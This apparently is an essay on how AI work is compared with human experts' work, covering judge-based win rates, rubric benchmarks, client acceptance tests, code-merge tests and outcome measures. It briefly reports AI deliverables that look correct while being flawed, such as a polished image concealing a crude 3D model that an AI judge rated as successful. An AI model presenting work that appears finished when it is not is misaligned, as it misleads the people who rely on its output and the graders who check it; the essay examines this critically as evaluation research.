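| GPT-4o | 348 | 12.5% |

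The two tests agree about the large gaps and disagree only about whether Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4 is better, so AI grading does give some information. But almost any sensible judge could tell GPT-5.5's work from GPT-4o's, and buyers mostly need help choosing between models that are close. OpenAI didn't say who graded the top three models, so the agreement there may be between two sets of AI judges.

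Mollick's point about public questions is separate. If a developer has trained a model on the 220 tasks, the model's work on them may be excellent, and a perfect judge would rate it highly. The rating would still exaggerate how well the model handles new work.

Version 2 replaced the single judge with the panel in June 2026. According to Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026), Mollick again objected that AI judges were grading public questions, and added that the source of the human rating was unclear. Artificial Analysis' announcement gave human performance a rating of 1000 without explaining whose work this represented or how often the judges had compared it with a model's. In the GDPval paper, Patwardhan and colleagues mention publishing the prompts and reference files but not the experts' deliverables, which adds to the doubt about where the human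 rating came from.

The three AI judges may all favor the way AI models write, which would lower the human rating. Averaging their verdicts wouldn't remove a bias they share. This could help explain why GDPval-AA put GPT-5.5 ahead of people by 531 points when the model's GDPval score implied a lead of at most 300. But that bias would explain the whole difference only if the judges preferred AI work about 79% of the time when it was no better than the human's. That seems too high, so differences in tools and in the choice of comparisons probably contributed too.

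Two days later, Mollick asked where AA-Briefcase's human scores were, according to Blockchain.News' *AA Briefcase Benchmark Reveals Claude Leads, Costs* (2026). The current leaderboard still has none. Artificial Analysis doesn't appear to have answered him directly, but it has since acted on part of the criticism by giving private tests more weight in its main index. It has re-anchored GDPval-AA to an AI model, so neither GDPval-AA nor AA-Briefcase now compares AI with people. This avoids the problem of an unclear human rating but doesn't solve it.

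### Whether an AI grader could see more than experts

An AI grader can read every reference file and recalculate every total, while an expert with two hours has to choose what to check. Its training may also cover areas of law that a particular lawyer has never practiced. If one lawyer in five would notice a trap in a contract, a model with broad legal knowledge might detect it nearly every time.

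Current judges can't always use these advantages. GDPval's automated grader could run Python, which would let it test a spreadsheet. Artificial Analysis gives its GDPval-AA judges the files as text and images, and doesn't mention letting them run anything.

The judges are also weaker than the best models they grade. On AA-Briefcase, Claude Opus 5, one of the three judges, is rated 158 points below Claude Sonnet 5.5. On the Elo scale used in chess, Sonnet would win about 71% of their comparisons with that gap. The other two judges aren't among the top 15 entries. A judge can recognize work it couldn't have produced, but it may also miss what makes the best work better. Using newer judges would help, but it could shift all the ratings and make them impossible to compare with last year's.

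If a stronger AI grader disagreed with the experts, the experts might have missed something or the grader might be wrong, and the disagreement alone wouldn't show which. To find out, testers need pairs of deliverables where they know which one is better without relying on either judgment.

Researchers could make pairs in which one version is known to be better by damaging good work. For example, a leading specialist could remove the four words that close a loophole in an excellent contract. The AI grader and a group of ordinary lawyers would then choose between the two versions. If the AI picks the intact contract 95% of the time and the lawyers pick it 60% of the time, the AI can detect a difference that most of them miss. Some pairs should differ by four words that have no legal effect, to check whether the grader confidently prefers one version when neither is better.

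Testers could also collect real cases in which the AI grader and most of the experts chose different deliverables, and have specialists spend several days on each. If the specialists sided with the AI in 40 of 60 cases, luck would be an unlikely explanation, since a split that uneven would happen less than 2% of the time if each side were equally likely to be right.

The specialists might need the AI's reasons to find a subtle flaw, but those reasons could also persuade them of a flaw that doesn't exist. In a random half of the cases, testers could have the AI argue for the verdict it had rejected, without telling the specialists which half. If the specialists accepted 70% of the sincere arguments and 65% of the insincere ones, the audit would mostly be measuring how persuasive the AI was. If they accepted only 10% of the insincere ones, the AI's reasons would be worth considering.

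Both methods depend on specialists who can recognize the better work once they have enough time or help. To go beyond that point, testers could use old documents whose flaws nobody noticed at the time, such as contracts that failed in court years after good lawyers had approved them. The grader would have to choose between such a contract and a similar one that held up, without having seen either ruling in its training data. There may not be many suitable cases, and some contracts fail because of an unusual judge or a change in the law. But a grader that reliably picked the contracts that held up would be detecting something that the lawyers who approved the failed ones had missed.

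## Tests of quality that do not rest on preference

Testers can judge work without asking a grader which of two deliverables she prefers. They can check it against a written standard, ask whether the person who needs it would accept it, or put it to use and measure what happens. A contract that holds up in court for years has passed a test of the last kind, though few tests of AI can wait that long. Win rates can't show that AI work is far better than an expert's, so it matters whether any of these tests can.

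### Meeting every criterion

Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for law firms, released a test of AI legal work in May 2026 that strictly applies a written standard. It has 1,250 tasks and more than 75,000 criteria, about 60 per task. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) gives an example in which a partner at a law firm wants a memo about the purchase of a fictional software company for $458 million. Some of the company's contracts give the other party new rights if the company is sold. The AI has to find those contracts among the files, work out the risks and recommend what to do. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine problems that Harvey planted in the files.

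The memo passes only if it meets all 57. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that finds eight of ten risks isn't 80% useful, because a missing risk could change the price of the deal or surface after it closes. That is true of a serious risk, but a partner whose memo lacks one deadline would probably just add it.

The scores in the table come from Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which uses 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. They date from 19 November.

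| Model | Criteria met | Tasks with every criterion met |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 96.1% | 23.3% |
| Muse Ember | 95.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6% | 16.3% |

The median task in Artificial Analysis' version of this test has 55 criteria, so a model that meets 96.3% of them misses about two. If the misses fell at random, it would pass about 13% of tasks (0.963^55). Gemini passes twice as many, so its misses must be concentrated in some of the tasks.

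Scoring this way magnifies grading mistakes. If the judges wrongly failed 1% of the criteria a memo met, a flawless memo graded on 55 criteria would pass only about 58% of the time. The criteria can also be faulty. Before the latest round, Harvey removed 17 that no deliverable could satisfy. If each belonged to a different task, 14% of the tasks had been impossible to pass.

The ranking also depends on the setup. Claude Fable 5 came first with 14.2% in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), but the newer Claude Fable 5.2 is 37th of 44 on Vals AI's list, with 5%. The two versions of the benchmark use different software and judges, so the lower score isn't good evidence that Claude got worse at law.

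Scores are similar on GDP.pdf, Surge AI's test of reasoning over long professional documents, which is separate from GDPval. GPT-6 Astra led it in September (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Gemini 4 Neon now leads Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, meeting every criterion on 33.4% of tasks.

### How 27% can sit beside 84.9%

The best models fail about two thirds or more of the tasks on these tests, yet GPT-5.5 matched or beat the expert in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the contrast, but even in a single set of memos, most could fail a test like these and most could still match or beat the expert's memo in a comparison.

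If an AI missed an average of two criteria per memo and a lawyer missed four, a grader who counted misses would rate the AI's memo as good as or better than the lawyer's about 85% of the time. But only 14% of the AI's memos and 2% of the lawyer's would meet every criterion. These figures assume that misses follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare random events.

Gemini's 27% is therefore no evidence that AI does worse legal work than lawyers. Vals AI's leaderboard has no human score, so a comparison would require giving lawyers the same tasks. If experienced lawyers passed 5% and an AI passed 95%, that would be strong evidence of a large difference in quality. It would also be easier to interpret than a win rate, because a client knows what a complete memo is worth.

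A rubric score, like a win rate, can't go above 100%. If one memo meets all 57 criteria and another also restructures the purchase so that none of the risky contracts matters, both get full marks. Harvey could add a criterion for the restructuring, but only after somebody had thought of it.

Rubrics are more useful for separating content from appearance. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the rubrics and on analysis but worse on presentation. A single vote for the better deliverable could have hidden this difference.

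### Work that a client would accept

A deliverable can also meet every item on a rubric and still be work no client would want. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) found this in early trials, especially with design projects, so it dropped rubrics and had human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

The test has 240 freelance projects, most of which a professional had already done for pay. One client wanted a 3D model of her engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The mean time was 28.9 hours, because a few projects took more than 100. The team keeps 230 of the projects private so that developers can't train on them.

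The AI gets the client's brief and files. Three judges then compare its deliverable with the freelancer's, which they know is the reference. Each decides whether the AI's work is unacceptable, acceptable and as good as the reference, or better than it. The majority verdict counts, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects where the AI's work is judged at least as good as the reference.

The table combines the first results with those from an update about eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Center runs the test with Scale AI.

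| Model | Results published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1.7% |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 update | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 update | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 update | 15.8% |

Many of the early failures were crude. Judges found 36% of the deliverables incomplete and 18% corrupted or unusable. One typical failure was an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. The newer models also worked under better conditions, with up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI to criticize drafts, and some of the improvement must come from those conditions.

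The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% in GDPval. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would also agree 94% of the time, so the higher rate does not show that these judges were more reliable. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work gets harder to judge.

Judges have to open the project files, as one bathroom redesign shows. GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture of the room made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. An AI judge the Center tested rated 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects as successful, nearly three times the share that human judges did. The Center attributes this to AI judges' weak grasp of professional software.

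### Why the Remote Labor Index and GDPval disagree

GPT-5.5 scores 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, although both scores measure the share of its work rated at least as good as a professional's. Several differences between the tests could contribute to the gap.

The median Remote Labor Index project takes 11.5 hours, compared with five for the median public GDPval task. But length alone doesn't explain the gap. When the Center grouped the projects by how long they had taken the freelancers, the models' success rates were flat or rose slightly with length.

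Judges on the Remote Labor Index could reject usable work if it was clearly worse than the freelancer's, but that doesn't explain much of the gap with GDPval either. They rejected 98% of GPT-5's work, while in GDPval, judging by the experts' severity ratings, only about 18% of its work was unfit for use or worse.

The judges knew which deliverable was the professional's, which could have counted against the AI, whereas GDPval's graders saw unlabeled files. The judges also spent an average of 11 minutes per project, compared with 109 in GDPval. Short reviews tend to miss subtle flaws, which should have helped the AI. The human baseline may also be stronger, because freelancers who sold samples of their past work probably offered good ones.

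Results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index most likely differ because the two test different kinds of work. GDPval consists mainly of documents, spreadsheets and slides. The Remote Labor Index includes architecture, animation, product design and games, where the AI has to look at what it has made, or play it, to find the mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues report that AI's early successes on the index were mostly in audio, images, report writing and code for interactive charts.

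Testers could check this by having the Remote Labor Index's judges apply their question to GDPval's deliverables. Three judges per task, at 11 minutes each, would need about 125 hours for all 220 public tasks. If the AI's score stayed high, the type of work would be the main cause.

Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both tests are well defined and fairly self-contained. The scores therefore don't estimate how much of a profession AI can take over.

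Acceptance is also a poor way to show that AI work is far better than an expert's. The client either accepts the ring design or rejects it, so the automation rate can't exceed 100%, and it counts work that equals the freelancer's the same as work that surpasses it. The test also has an Elo rating that can rise above the human level, with the limits that all Elo ratings have. A price would be more informative. If clients would pay $200 for the freelancer's ring and $2,000 for the AI's, the difference would show how much more they valued the AI's, though they would pay only for improvements they could see.

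### Code that a maintainer would merge

Software projects have a formal way to accept work. A maintainer, who is responsible for the project's code, reviews each proposed change, called a pull request (PR), and either merges it or sends it back. METR found in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written PRs that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test. The AI agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments.

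Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent, designed its FrontierCode test to measure whether project maintainers would merge an AI's code changes. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. They set the requirements in advance, and automatic tests and AI graders, rather than the maintainers, check the AI's changes against them (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A change scores zero if it fails any "blocking" requirement, meaning one the maintainer would refuse to merge a change without.

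In one task, the AI has to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout the program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of each long warning and the old method for the rest. Someone who only ran the program would see the right text. But if someone later changed where the function sends its output, the first line would go to one place and the rest to another, which the maintainer's requirements rule out.

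In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. A change that meets every blocking requirement can still lose points for qualities such as readability, so the share of changes a maintainer would merge is probably somewhat higher than these scores. This version has more blocking requirements and larger tasks than the previous one, which widened the spread between the eight models in Cognition's table from 11 points to 28.

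Human programmers might not score well either. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the code the project merged, and its reviewers often found edge cases that the merged code handled badly. Cognition gives no score for human contributors, so 45.5% could be below or above their level.

### Asking the researchers who know the question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports a test in which the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers graded AI agents' attempts at the same questions. The main advantage of this design is that someone who has spent months on a problem may be able to recognize a better answer than their own. Each agent had $3,000 to spend on running the model, plus money for experiments.

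The authors scored the results 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). They objected to poorly chosen experiments and dense writing, and one called the agent's main conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. Both agents had spent less than half of the $3,000. The team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same weaknesses.

Two papers are a very small sample. The authors also knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach, but they were unusually well placed to notice a superb result because they knew which obstacles they had failed to overcome. A score of 6 would not have shown how far the agent had surpassed them. Dropping their own method and rebuilding their paper around the agent's would have been stronger evidence.

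### Carrying out the ideas

Reviewers of a research idea have to imagine how it will turn out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how much this matters by having people carry out the ideas.

In the team's earlier study, 49 researchers wrote ideas for research on language models. Another group of 79 reviewed these ideas alongside ones from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which were which. They rated the AI's ideas as significantly more novel.

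For the second study, the team recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one idea from their preferred topics. Of these ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from the AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote short papers about the results. Then 58 reviewers wrote 181 reviews, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives the average scores out of 10 before and after the experiments.

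| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI's ideas lost their lead on every measure. Their overall score fell by 2.0 points, compared with 0.6 for the human ideas, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). The human ideas finished ahead, but there were so few projects that their lead could easily be luck.

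Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work, but afterwards they could see whether it did and also noticed problems such as missing comparisons with existing methods. The AI's drop might partly reflect less effort, since researchers spent an average of 94 hours on AI ideas and 113 on human ideas. But reviewers rated the two groups' code as equally good and their projects as equally faithful to the original ideas.

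For individual projects, the first ratings also correlated only weakly with the final ratings in most cases, and the AI ideas that reviewers first rated most exciting tended to be rated less exciting than the others afterwards. Win rates on business plans and strategies may have the same problem, because graders also judge these before anyone has tried them.

Still, the final measure was a reviewer's rating. A method that worked ten times as well as any other could score at most 10 out of 10, and would score that only if the reviewers recognized how good it was.

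### Results that nobody has to rate

Some results can be measured directly. Cognition quotes a task from another coding test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which the AI must rewrite part of a program for analyzing networks. The new version has to give the same answers at least 5,000 times as fast. A version that ran 50,000 times as fast would be ten times better on this measure, even if no human expert understood how it worked. The test records only whether the AI met the 5,000-fold threshold, so testers would have to publish the speeds to show the difference.

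The same approach can compare AI work with that of leading experts. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) took 48 published computer science papers and deleted the code for each paper's main contribution. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI agents then had five hours, without internet access, to write better code than the researchers had. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the papers and GPT-6 Astra on 22. The researchers' code is a much more demanding baseline than one professional's everyday work. The count of successes doesn't show how large the improvements were, but the measurements behind it could.

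When work is judged by a measured result, the grader's ability doesn't limit how well it can score, because nobody has to understand why the work is good. The measure may still have a natural limit. A forecast's error can't be below zero, and a client can't do better than win her lawsuit, however good the brief is.

The bigger limitation is that most professional work can't be measured by a single number. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* notes that agents have beaten human experts at tasks such as improving the training of small language models, where a program can score every attempt. They failed when they had to decide what evidence would answer a research question.

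### A sales forecast under three tests

The theatre manager's sales forecast can illustrate all three approaches. Suppose an accountant and two AI systems each forecast next season's ticket sales for many theatres, with the results below.

| | Accountant | AI system A | AI system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often graders prefer it to the accountant's | Not applicable | 85% | 85% |
| Rubric criteria met | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
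| Average error once the season is over | 12% | 10% | 6% |

The graders vote in June, before the season starts, and prefer the AI forecasts for their clearer explanations of assumptions. Every forecast meets the rubric's requirements to use last year's sales, account for the festival and give a range. Only the sales figures show that system B's error is half the accountant's, while system A's is barely smaller than the accountant's.

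The sales figures arrive about a year later, and by then the AI systems may be out of date. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 in eight months. Testers could save time by using past seasons, but only if the AI hadn't already come across them or news of what happened.

Luck also affects which forecast is closer. If the errors follow bell curves and are independent, the accountant's forecast would still be closer than system B's in about 30% of cases. Measuring B's advantage of six percentage points to within two points either way would take about 100 theatres, and in practice more, because one harsh winter could throw off every forecast at once.

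The manager can also change the result by acting on the forecast. If system B predicts high sales, she may add performances and buy more advertising, and so sell more tickets. Testers can prevent this by keeping the forecasts sealed until the season ends.

A fundraising plan can't be kept sealed until the results are in, because it produces no results until someone carries it out. A charming director might then raise a lot of money with a poor plan. To separate the plan's effect from the director's, testers would have to assign plans to many theatres at random, as Si and colleagues did with research ideas. That is expensive. At the rates they paid, carrying out and reviewing 43 ideas cost about $123,000, or nearly $2,900 per idea, not including computing, compared with about $86 for one expert review in GDPval.

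At those prices, outcome measures can't replace grading, but a small sample could check whether graders' preferences predict outcomes. Testers could follow 100 pairs of forecasts to the end of the season and count how often the graders had preferred the more accurate one. A rate of 80% would make votes a useful shortcut for judging forecasts, but if the rate was 52%, a high win rate would be no reason to trust the AI's forecasts, even if the graders had all agreed.
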